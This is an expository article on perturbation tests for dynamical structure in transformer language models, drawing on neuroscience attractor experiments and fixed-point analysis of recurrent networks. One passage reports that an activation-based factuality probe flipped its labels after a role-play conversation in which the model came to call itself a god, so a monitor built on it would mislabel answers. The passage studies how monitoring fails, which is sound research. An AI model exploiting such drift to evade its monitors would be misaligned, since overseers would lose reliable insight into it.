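# Perturbation Tests for Dynamical Structure in Language Models

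## What it means to perturb a language model and watch it recover

A perturbation test is an experiment in which a researcher pushes a system off its course, stops pushing, and records what happens next. In a large language model, the push is a brief change to the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The researcher then lets the model keep running and compares it with a reference run, which is identical except that it lacks the change. The disturbed run may return to the reference run, stay some distance from it, or move further away. Researchers hope to learn from the outcome whether the model's internals have dynamics of their own or whether each new piece of text sets them afresh.

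Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's open 32-layer model. At each layer, the model represents every word or word fragment of its input as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. They took the activation for a word such as "Dust", subtracted the average activation for a set of baseline words, and scaled the difference to length one. They added a multiple of this vector at one layer and made no changes at later layers. At every layer, they compared the activations from runs with and without the added vector. They measured the cosine of the angle between the activations, which is 1 when both point the same way, and the size of their difference along the added vector. The cosine rose back toward 1, and the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

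The disturbance faded along its original direction, but a trace of it travelled elsewhere and grew into an answer, as a companion experiment by the same team shows. The team added the vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the text. At layer 3, all 32 of the components that fetch information from earlier words had shifted most strongly toward the disturbed sentence. When the team decoded the activation at the last word to identify which sentence had received the vector, the answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Whether the model "recovered" therefore depends on where one measures, and explaining why requires some description of the model's internal structure.

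### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. The running sum at one token position is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as

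$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, and it takes in tokens 1 to $i$ but never later ones.

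Attention multiplies each activation by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output at token $i$ is a weighted average of the values, where the weight on token $j$ is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})$ and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. An earlier token therefore affects a later one more when its key better matches the later token's query.

To generate text, the model predicts probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and appends it to the input, and the model runs again. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. After a prompt of $M$ tokens and $T$ generated tokens, the cache holds $M+T$ entries (*Moment-KV*, 2026).

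A change to one token's activation at one layer can spread in only a few ways. It passes to higher layers through the residual stream at its own position. From the next layer on, it also alters that token's keys and values, so attention can carry it to later tokens but not to earlier ones. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) maps this spread in a 64-layer model. During generation, the change can also affect which token is selected, and the changed text is then input to everything that follows.

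### The vocabulary of dynamical systems

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules for how they change over time. The state is the values of those variables at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. A fixed point is a state that the rules leave unchanged, such as a pendulum hanging still. An attractor is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is the state of rest at the bottom. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. For a ship in waves, the basin of the upright position contains every combination of tilt and rolling speed from which the ship rights itself.

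How a system with a line attractor responds to a push depends on the direction of the push. For example, a ball in a level gutter rolls back down if it is pushed up the side, but if it is pushed along the gutter, it comes to rest in a new place and stays there. Its resting place therefore records how far it has moved along the gutter, but not whether it was pushed sideways.

Two further quantities describe small pushes. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in the next state for a small change in the present one. For the pendulum, it tells how one extra degree of tilt now alters both tilt and speed a moment later. If all its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along its own special directions) have size below 1 at a fixed point, small deviations die out. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate or converge.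 Weather is the usual example, since two almost identical states of the atmosphere drift apart until a forecast is worthless. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the version for a run of $K$ steps with Jacobians $J_0, \dots, J_{K-1}$:

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\,\log \sigma_{\max}\big(J_{K-1} \cdots J_0\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the combined matrix stretches any vector. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, an error of one millionth reaches size one after about 138 steps.

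### Layer time and token time

All of these definitions depend on what counts as time. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same rule to a stored state, so its time steps are obvious. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) concede that transformers lack such built-in dynamics and treat the layers as time steps instead. Tokens can also serve as time steps, but this gives a different system.

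In layer time, the model processes a fixed text and the state moves from layer to layer by $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$. Each layer has its own weights and hence its own rule, $f_\ell$. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, the same two researchers, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), computed the Jacobian of every layer in three open models and found that the rules differ in kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers mostly rotate small changes into new directions, while the late layers come closer to stretching or shrinking them along fixed axes. The run ends after somewhere between 6 and about 100 steps, which is Farid's range for the depth of current models, so it is too short to show where the state would eventually settle. Researchers can still measure whether a disturbance shrinks within the layers that remain, and *Transformer Dynamics* accordingly describes "attractor-like"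 behaviour in the lower layers.

The activation at one position is also only part of the full state. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) expresses the model's response as a function of the activation at the last token and everything else that the later layers use. If a changed input makes the model answer incorrectly, copying the last token's activation from the original run into the changed run may not restore the answer, because the rest of the context still comes from the changed run.

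In token time, by contrast, the weights are the same at every step, so a single rule applies throughout, and a run can last for thousands of steps. But the state is now the whole context. In an ordinary run, the tokens so far specify the state, since they determine the cache. After a perturbation, the cache also holds entries that the text alone would not have produced, and these are part of the state too. Either way, the state grows with every token and can never return to an earlier value. Even when a model is stuck repeating one sentence, its context is longer each time, and the difference is measurable. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Farid found that the repeated token's lead over the next most likely token widened from one repetition to the next before levelling off. Claims about loops or attractors in token time are therefore claims about part of the state, usually the last few tokens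 or their activations. Sampling also adds chance, so two runs from the same context can diverge without a perturbation.

So "attractor" is an approximation in both cases. In layer time, the run is too short and the rule changes from layer to layer, and in token time, only a projection of the state can return.

### Features set by the token, or a state that persists

Much work on reading the internals of language models starts from a static picture. It treats an activation as a sum of fixed directions, each standing for some concept, plus a remainder:

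$$h_i = \sum_c \beta_{i,c}\, r_c + \epsilon_i .$$

The coefficients $\beta_{i,c}$ vary from token to token, but the direction $r_c$ has the same meaning at every token. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn such directions from recorded activations, also assume independence across tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that their usual training objective treats the features at one token as independent of those at every other token. Real activations depend strongly on earlier ones. In the two models examined, the activations of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one.

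That number shows a strong correlation with the past, which could arise in more than one way. Suppose a model is reading a French letter and some direction for "French" is active at every token. Each French word might activate it afresh, or the first few words might put the model into a state that lasts, even across a date or an English name. The update rule might also depend on context, so that a push toward French would fade quickly in the middle of an English manual but linger in a bilingual conversation. Researchers use perturbation tests to determine whether an activation pattern reflects a feature that the current token sets, or a state that persists on its own and updates in a way that depends on what came before.

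Recording more activations does not show whether a quantity sustains itself or copies an input that persists. In one toy system, the quantity sustains itself, $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is random noise. In another, $x_t$ copies an input $u_t$, which persists through $u_{t+1} = 0.9\,u_t + e_t$. Recordings of $x$ from the two systems have identical statistics. If we add 1 to $x$ at a single moment, 0.9 of the push remains after one step in the first system, and about 0.35 after ten. In the second, the push is gone at the next step because the input overwrites it.

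The language of a text is a lingering input of this kind, since a letter in French tends to stay in French. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that feature signals outlast the token that triggered them and fade more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones, as one would expect from both toy systems. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that different circuits can produce identical activity, and *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) concludes that a model fitted to recordings therefore cannot in general be taken as the true mechanism. A language model is easier to study than a brain because researchers can record every activation and know every weight, but this still does not show which of the many available routes sustains a given pattern.

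An intervention can mislead too. On a plot, the instant recovery of the second toy system would look like a very strong attractor, although nothing in that system pulls $x$ back. Khona and Fiete make the same point about brain circuits. Although an attractor implies return after a push, a circuit can also return without one, because outside input can erase the disturbance. They look for states that stay the same when the inputs vary or disappear.

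The answer matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a classifier that separates factual from non-factual answers using the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model plays a believer in chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions, but it flipped on questions about chakras, so a monitor built on it would have labeled factual answers as non-factual and vice versa. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero.

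Steering, which means adding a direction to activations to change behaviour, had a similar problem. Adding a direction that biased the model toward "yes" in an empty conversation biased it toward "no" after the chakra conversation, but the same method worked much as before after a conversation about machine consciousness. These results are evidence against every direction having a fixed meaning. They do not establish a persistent state, because the whole conversation stayed in the context during each measurement and the model could have used it anew for every question.

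How long a push lasts also affects how one has to steer. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) mentions that later layers undid the change when steering was applied at a single layer, so the experiment steered at other layers as well. Across tokens, by contrast, Zhu and Zhu found in tests on four models and five tasks that steering for a short span, sometimes for a single token at the end of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. The altered cache entries and the words the model had already written under steering could both carry that effect forward, and their experiments do not separate the two.

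## Origins in neuroscience and recurrent networks

Neuroscientists used perturbation tests to learn how a brain circuit retains information. When an animal has to remember something for a few seconds, some of its neurons keep firing after the cue has gone. The neurons might sustain this activity by exciting one another, a mechanism inside each cell might prolong its firing, or another part of the brain might keep sending a signal. Recordings can look alike in all three cases. With optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, researchers can briefly silence or excite part of a circuit and then see whether the population returns to its earlier pattern of activity.

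### Pushing a brain circuit off course

Inagaki and colleagues compared two kinds of memory in the frontal cortex of mice that had to remember, during a short delay, which of two movements to make. Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) explains the difference with a ball. In one kind, activity can stay at any level, like a ball on flat ground. In the other, it has to settle at one of two levels, like a ball that falls into one of two valleys. Researchers can distinguish the two by briefly disturbing the activity with light, because a ball on flat ground stays where the push leaves it, while a ball in a valley rolls back unless the push carries it over the ridge.

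The results favoured the valleys. During the delay, activity moved toward one of two end points, one for each direction of movement, and usually recovered after a disturbance. Occasionally it went to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. If another region had held the memory and restored the activity after the light went off, the activity should have returned to the correct end point every time. That it sometimes settled at the wrong one suggests that the disturbance changed the memory itself, although connected regions may have switched along with it. The team also recorded the voltage of single cells and injected current into them. According to the Simons Foundation, the cells' internal dynamics did not slow down during the delay and the number of bursts did not change, so a mechanism inside the cells was an unlikely explanation.

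Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a statistical model to the activity of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus and found an approximate line attractor. Position along the line tracked the intensity of aggression. But activity would rise in the same way if these neurons only copied a slowly rising input. Testing for a line attractor requires pushing the activity both along the line and away from it. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) did both in the hypothalamus of male mice, in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*.

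Aiming light at individual neurons requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting. The team therefore let the mice watch other mice fight, which engages largely the same neurons. They used a model and recordings made while the mice watched to identify the neurons that contributed most to a slow dimension, along the supposed line, and to a fast dimension at right angles to it. They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated five neurons at a time with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart.

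In eight mice, the effects of successive pulses to the slow-dimension neurons added up. Activity fell after each pulse but stayed above its starting level, and it stopped climbing after the third pulse, presumably because the line has an end. In seven mice, pulses to the fast-dimension neurons produced a response that died away before the next pulse. That decay alone is weak evidence for an attractor, since a response can also fade without one. Stronger evidence came from a combined test, in which the team first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it sideways. The activity returned to its new position on the line rather than to the original baseline. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move the activity along either one.

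Slow-dimension neurons that the light had not targeted also accumulated the pulses, even when the team excluded neurons within 50 micrometres of a target. Connections between neurons therefore seem to contribute to the persistence. The measured strength of these connections accounted for 87% of the variance in the activity's decay time across the eight mice, but only about 1% of the variance in how fast activity rose when a fight began. An outside input may therefore drive the rise, while the local circuit sustains the activity afterwards.

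In the team's simulations, fast synapses could not sustain activity for the observed 50 to 200 seconds at the measured connection density, but slow chemical signals lasting about 20 seconds could. If the real circuit works this way, part of its memory is in a chemical variable that recordings of neural activity do not show.

### Two explanations for the same recordings

In 2013, Mante and colleagues investigated why the same stimulus has different effects in different contexts. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots and reported either the motion or the colour, depending on the context. Signals about the irrelevant property still reached the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, so it seemed unlikely that the brain filtered them out earlier. The researchers then trained an artificial recurrent network on the same task. Its activity resembled the main features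 of the monkeys' neural activity, and it selected the relevant signal through its own recurrent dynamics.

On a line attractor, this selection comes down to a dot product, as *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains. A pulse of evidence pushes the state in some direction $\mathbf{i}$. Most of the push decays, and the lasting movement along the line is $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}$, where the selection vector $\mathbf{s}$ depends on the recurrent dynamics. For two contexts, 1 and 2, the difference in the lasting effect of the same stimulus is

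$$\mathbf{s}_1\cdot\mathbf{i}_1-\mathbf{s}_2\cdot\mathbf{i}_2=(\mathbf{s}_1-\mathbf{s}_2)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{i}_1+\mathbf{i}_2}{2}+\frac{\mathbf{s}_1+\mathbf{s}_2}{2}\cdot(\mathbf{i}_1-\mathbf{i}_2).$$

The first term on the right comes from a change in the recurrent dynamics and the second from a change in the input. Suppose a flash of colour moves the decision in the colour context but has no lasting effect in the motion context. Either the selection vector or the input may have turned to make the two perpendicular in the motion context, with the same effect on the decision.

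Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, compared the two explanations on the monkey recordings. They fitted linear models of the form

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B_m u_m(t)+B_c u_c(t),$$

where $x_t$ is a list of up to 18 numbers that summarises the neural population, $u_m$ and $u_c$ are the motion and colour signals, $B_m$ and $B_c$ determine the directions in which these signals push the state, and $A$ is the recurrent dynamics. In one model, only $A$ could differ between the contexts, and in another, only $B_m$ and $B_c$ could. Both predicted held-out conditions about equally well. A model in which only the starting state could differ did much worse. The recordings therefore show that context changes the processing, but they leave open where.

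The input explanation needed only modest changes in the motion and colour signals. In one monkey, the motion signal was on average 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the colour signal was 22% weaker. The direction of the motion signal also turned by about 33 degrees between contexts, and that of the colour signal by about 25 degrees. Changes this small are hard to see in plots of the activity, which may be why the explanation had looked unlikely.

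Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both models to the activity of an artificial network whose inputs did not change with context, so they knew which model was correct. Both models again fitted equally well. Only indirect signs, such as a very large number of dimensions, identified the wrong one. The fits to the monkey data had no such signs.

A push could separate the two explanations, according to the team's simulations. They disturbed $x$ at the start of a trial and followed the difference from the undisturbed run. In the model with context-dependent recurrence, disturbances in several directions grew before they decayed, whereas in the model with context-dependent inputs they only decayed. A stable system can amplify a disturbance for a while, as a small example shows. Take

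$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of $(0,1)$ becomes $(2,\,0.5)$ after one step, then $(2,\,0.25)$ and $(1.5,\,0.125)$, so it roughly doubles in length before it shrinks. Mathematicians call such a matrix non-normal. Growth over a few steps after a push therefore doesn't prove that a system is unstable.

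The team simulated these pushes rather than applying them to monkeys. A third model, in which both the recurrence and the inputs could vary, gave results in between, so a real experiment might place the brain somewhere between the two explanations. The contrast was also much clearer in the whole state than along the direction that encodes the decision. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* gives another reason to measure the whole state, because activity outside the directions that encode the task can affect the decision.

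When researchers cannot perturb a circuit directly, they can use its natural variability. Activity differs a little from trial to trial even when a monkey sees the same stimulus and makes the same choice. To study these residual dynamics, researchers subtract the average activity at each moment and measure how each trial's deviation evolves. The subtraction also removes any input that is identical on every trial. In the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making decisions, the deviations consistently faded, and the rotating activity patterns around the time of eye movements appeared to come from inputs.

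Inputs that vary from trial to trial do not disappear, however. Suppose a region follows $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$ and its input follows $u_{t+1}=b\,u_t+e_t$, where $e_t$ is random noise. If we predict each deviation from the one before by linear regression, the coefficient is

$$\frac{a+b}{1+ab}$$

instead of $a$. If the region only copies its input, $a=0$ and the coefficient is $b$. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.9$ the coefficient is about 0.97, higher than either.

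Another approach is to measure the inputs and put them into the model. Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025), in *BRAID*, describe the hidden state of a neural population by

$$x_{k+1}=A_{fw}(x_k)+K_{fw}(u_k)+w_k,$$

where $A_{fw}$ is the intrinsic dynamics, $u_k$ the measured inputs and $w_k$ the unmeasured ones. One network estimates the current state from the recordings so far. A second network then predicts several steps ahead from the inputs alone, with no new recordings. Over those steps, a good forecast depends on getting the intrinsic dynamics right, because fresh data cannot correct the state. On recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey making a series of reaches, including sensory inputs improved the forecasts. The method separates out only the inputs that somebody has measured, though, and a predictable but unmeasured input could still end up in $A_{fw}$.

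### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

In an artificial network, researchers know every input and can set it to zero, so they can search for attractors directly. A recurrent network combines each item it reads with its stored state, called the hidden state. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, write its dynamics as $\dot x=F(x)$, where $\dot x$ is the speed and direction in which the state is moving, and search for states that minimise

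$$q(x)=\tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2 .$$

At a fixed point, $q$ is zero. Minimising $q$ finds stable fixed points, and it also finds saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others, and slow points, where the state barely moves. Running the network until it settles would find stable fixed points but miss saddles.

Near such a point $x^*$, the effect of a small displacement $\delta x$ is approximately linear:

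$$F(x^*+\delta x)\approx F(x^*)+F'(x^*)\,\delta x,$$

where $F'$ is the Jacobian. The approximation is useful if the linear term is larger than both the remaining motion $F(x^*)$ and the second-order term that the formula leaves out. At a fixed point the remaining motion is zero, so the approximation holds for any sufficiently small push. At a slow point the push must also be large enough to outweigh the drift.

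Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. The researchers then varied the strength of the pulse that flips one bit. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until one was strong enough to carry it across to the other memory. The saddle corresponds to the ridge between the two valleys in the mouse experiment, but here the researchers could compute its location.

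Fixed points can also depend on the input. A second network generated sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only for that input value. More recently, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) went beyond linear approximations in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* by fitting nonlinear models on low-dimensional surfaces that pass through the fixed points.

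Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied fixed-point analysis to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps, trained on Yelp reviews. They found about 500 approximate fixed points of this network along a one-dimensional curve. Positive words moved the network's state one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. When the researchers started the network from states typical of its normal operation and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

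Near a fixed point, a displacement along a direction whose Jacobian eigenvalue is $\lambda_a$ falls to 37% of its size after

$$\tau_a=\left|\frac{1}{\log|\lambda_a|}\right|$$

tokens. This time constant was about 1,000 tokens for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can carry information from the beginning of a review to its end. A word $x$ that the network read $k$ steps ago contributes

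$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\,r_a\,\big(\ell_a^{\top}J^{\mathrm{inp}}x\big)$$

to the present state. Here $J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ is the immediate effect of the word, the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that effect will decay at rate $\lambda_a$, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which that part moves the state. For the slowest direction $\lambda_1\approx1$, so a word counts nearly the same wherever it stands. The vector $\ell_1$ does the job of the selection vector in the monkey task.

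A network of this kind has a persistent state, but its response to a word does not depend on context. In the linear approximation around a given point, "good" adds the same amount after "not" as after "very", and the prediction is the sum of the words' contributions. If this were the whole mechanism, shuffling the words of a review would hardly change the prediction. Shuffling reduced accuracy by about 4% in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020).

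### How "not" changes the next word

The network in that study was a GRU, another gated recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews. It updates its hidden state by $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$ and computes the sentiment as $w^{\top}h_t+b$. The first linearisation is around a fixed point $h^*$ on the line, with zero input:

$$\Delta h_t\approx J^{\mathrm{rec}}\big|_{(h^*,0)}\,\Delta h_{t-1}+J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,0)}\,x_t .$$

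The displacement $\Delta h$ is the state's displacement from the fixed point. The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ describes how much of this displacement remains at the next step, and the input Jacobian $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ describes how a word changes the state. Since the formula evaluates both matrices at the fixed point, it can describe how the network accumulates sentiment, but not how the word "not" reverses it.

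Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore add a second linearisation, around the state $h^{\mathrm{mod}}$ that a modifier word such as "not" or "extremely" leaves behind. They expand only in the next word:

$$h_t-F(h^{\mathrm{mod}},0)\approx J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},0)}\,x_t .$$

The term $F(h^{\mathrm{mod}},0)$ is the state the network would reach without a next word, so the left side is the effect of that word alone. The modifier influences this effect because it determines the state at which one computes $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$.

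They first tried this on an artificial language in which they knew exactly what each modifier should do. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The trained network had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved its state along the line, while modifiers pushed the state off the line, for one step after "extremely" and for four after "not". The second linearisation reproduced about 92% of the full update's effect on the output. Deleting one direction from the state after "extremely" eliminated the modifier's effect on a following "bad", and deleting one pair of directions eliminated the effect of "not".

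In real reviews nobody had labelled the modifiers, so the researchers searched for them. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they placed the network on the line, fed it the word and computed

$$\Delta J^{\mathrm{inp}}=J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},0)}-J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,0)} .$$

Most words changed the input Jacobian very little. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "worst". The quantity $w^{\top}\Delta J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ gives the change in a later word's effect on the verdict. After "the", this change was close to zero for all words. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", positive words had a smaller effect and negative words became more positive.

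To see how long the change lasts, the researchers put blank padding tokens after a single modifier. The state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions perpendicular to the line captured 96.2% of the variation among the states after modifiers, and displacements along them decayed with mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. At those rates, about 2% of a displacement along the first direction and 10% of one along the second would remain after ten tokens. The word "zero" pushed the state only in the direction with the faster decay, which fits phrases such as "zero stars", where the modifier matters for the next word.

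A simple formula ties the two linearisations together:

$$J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},0)}\approx J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,0)}+\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big[(h^{\mathrm{mod}}-h^*)^{\top}m^p\Big]A^p .$$

Each bracket is the distance of the state from the line along a direction $m^p$, and it sets how strongly the fixed matrix $A^p$ alters the response to words. The formula accounted for 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers with one such term, and 98% with three. As the state moves back to the line, the brackets shrink and the normal response returns.

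Suppose, using invented numbers, that "good" normally adds 1 to the verdict. A preceding "not" initially changes this by −2, and the change decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens. With $k$ tokens in between, "good" then adds $1-2e^{-k/4.3}$, which is −1 directly after "not", about zero after three intervening tokens, and 0.8 after ten. Only the state differs between these cases, while the rule $F$ and the meaning of the input "good" stay the same.

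These measurements show that the modifier directions correlate with contextual processing. To test whether the network depends on these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the component of the hidden state in a three-dimensional modifier subspace at every step as the network processed the test reviews. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. On example sentences, the network still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" had no effect. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect, so the drop in accuracy was not a general result of altering the hidden state.

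The network's initial state also lay far from the line and acted like an intensifier, so the first words of a review counted for more. Removing the two main modifier directions from this state alone lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane did not lower it. The last words of a review also counted for more, because each word's effect began with a burst that faded over about 50 tokens. Adding 50 padding tokens let the burst fade before the network classified the review, and it misclassified 20 more test reviews. Both effects are real but small compared with that of the modifiers.

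The researchers also tested whether the mechanism was sufficient. A model that adds up a fixed weight for each word reached 93.57% accuracy on Yelp, and the GRU reached 95.84%. Adding modifier weights that fade exponentially, plus similar terms for the beginning and end of a review, raised the additive model's accuracy to 95.63%, which closes about 90% of the gap.

The 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found line attractors in simpler recurrent networks without gates. In the 2020 study, however, the ungated network had no clear modifier subspace, and shuffling the words did not hurt its performance. It could keep a running total, but "not" barely changed its response to "awesome". A persistent state and a context-dependent response are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own evidence.

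The analysis also gives "context-dependent dynamics" an exact meaning. A network with fixed weights has context-dependent dynamics if different histories leave it in states where $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ or $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ differs, so that the same word has a different effect or the same displacement decays differently. If both Jacobians were the same in every state, earlier words could still shift the total, but they could not change what a later word adds to it. The definition gives measurable predictions about which words change the response, in what direction and for how many tokens, and which part of the state one must remove to eliminate the change.

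The network's handling of "not" also makes the two explanations of the monkey recordings less opposed. The word changes how strongly the next input acts. An outside observer might well describe this as a context-dependent input, but the network's recurrent state causes the change. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear dynamics inside the prefrontal cortex could modulate its inputs in a similar way. Context can also select a different attractor. In networks trained to judge causes and effects, *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* finds a separate line attractor for each question the network has to answer.

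In a recurrent network, the past affects the next step only through the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, so removing a subspace from that state at every step prevents the information in it from reaching later steps. In a transformer, information from earlier tokens can also reach later ones directly through the cache. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo deferred networks with attention mechanisms to future work.

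## How a perturbation test is designed and read

A transformer keeps information about earlier tokens partly in its cache, so a researcher has to choose between perturbing the current token's residual stream and perturbing the stored keys and values. One may return to its unperturbed state while the other stays changed. The test also needs a prediction of how an ordinary transformer would respond, because without one almost any smooth curve can be mistaken for evidence of an attractor.

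### Choosing the push

The simplest perturbation is random noise, a vector of fixed length added in a random direction. It shows how stable the computation is in general. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so noise barely changes the representation of any particular concept.

Researchers usually disturb a concept by adding a feature direction, such as the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept.

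Patching computes the perturbation from a second run on a different input, such as a negative version of a positive film review. Let $h_b$ be the activation in the run under test, $h_s$ the activation in the second run, and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. The patch can add all of $\Delta$ to $h_b$, or add only the component along a chosen unit vector $u$, which gives $h_b + (u\cdot\Delta)\,u$.

A researcher can also leave the current activation alone and edit the cached keys and values. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped caches between a model and a further-trained version of it. Earlier positions influence later ones only through the cache, so the swap isolates the processing of past tokens from that of new ones. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a smaller edit that adds a direction only to the cached values. Many current models rotate each key, but not each value, by an angle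 that depends on the token's position, so a direction measured in the keys at one position does not carry over to another.

Inserted text certainly leads to states that the model can reach by itself. But the text stays in the context, so the perturbation never ends, unlike a pulse of light. It also shifts all later tokens to new positions. Comparing it with a neutral text of the same length controls only for this shift, not for the lasting perturbation.

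Where a perturbation is applied matters as much as its type. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a set of activations a complete cut if the output depends on the input only through them. For two inputs of equal length, all positions at one layer form a complete cut, and patching them all gives exactly the output of the other run. A single position is not a complete cut, because later layers still attend to the unpatched positions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, two film reviews differed in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The rest of the context can therefore pull the activation back toward the reference run after a patch at one position. On a plot, this would look as if the activation had corrected itself. Similarly, a second brain region could restore the activity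 of a disturbed one.

To see what a model does after a perturbation, the experimenter has to stop applying it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, patched the last token's activation either at one layer or at that layer and every later one. The single patch had less than 2% of the effect of the repeated patch. Repeated patching holds the activation in place, so later layers can't undo the change. But the single patch's weak effect doesn't prove that later layers undid it, because the relevant information may not have been at that position and layer.

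Repeated pushes also make growth hard to measure. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) perturbed the activations of Pythia-410M, a small open model, at each layer from 8 to 15. When they rotated the activations by a distance of 5, the displacement reached 35.9 by layer 15 and 123.8 by layer 23. The growth up to layer 15 includes the effect of seven further pushes after the first, so only the increase after layer 15, by a factor of about 3.4, comes from the model alone.

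The strength of a push needs a yardstick, because the same number can be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction $c$ of the stream's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat d,$$

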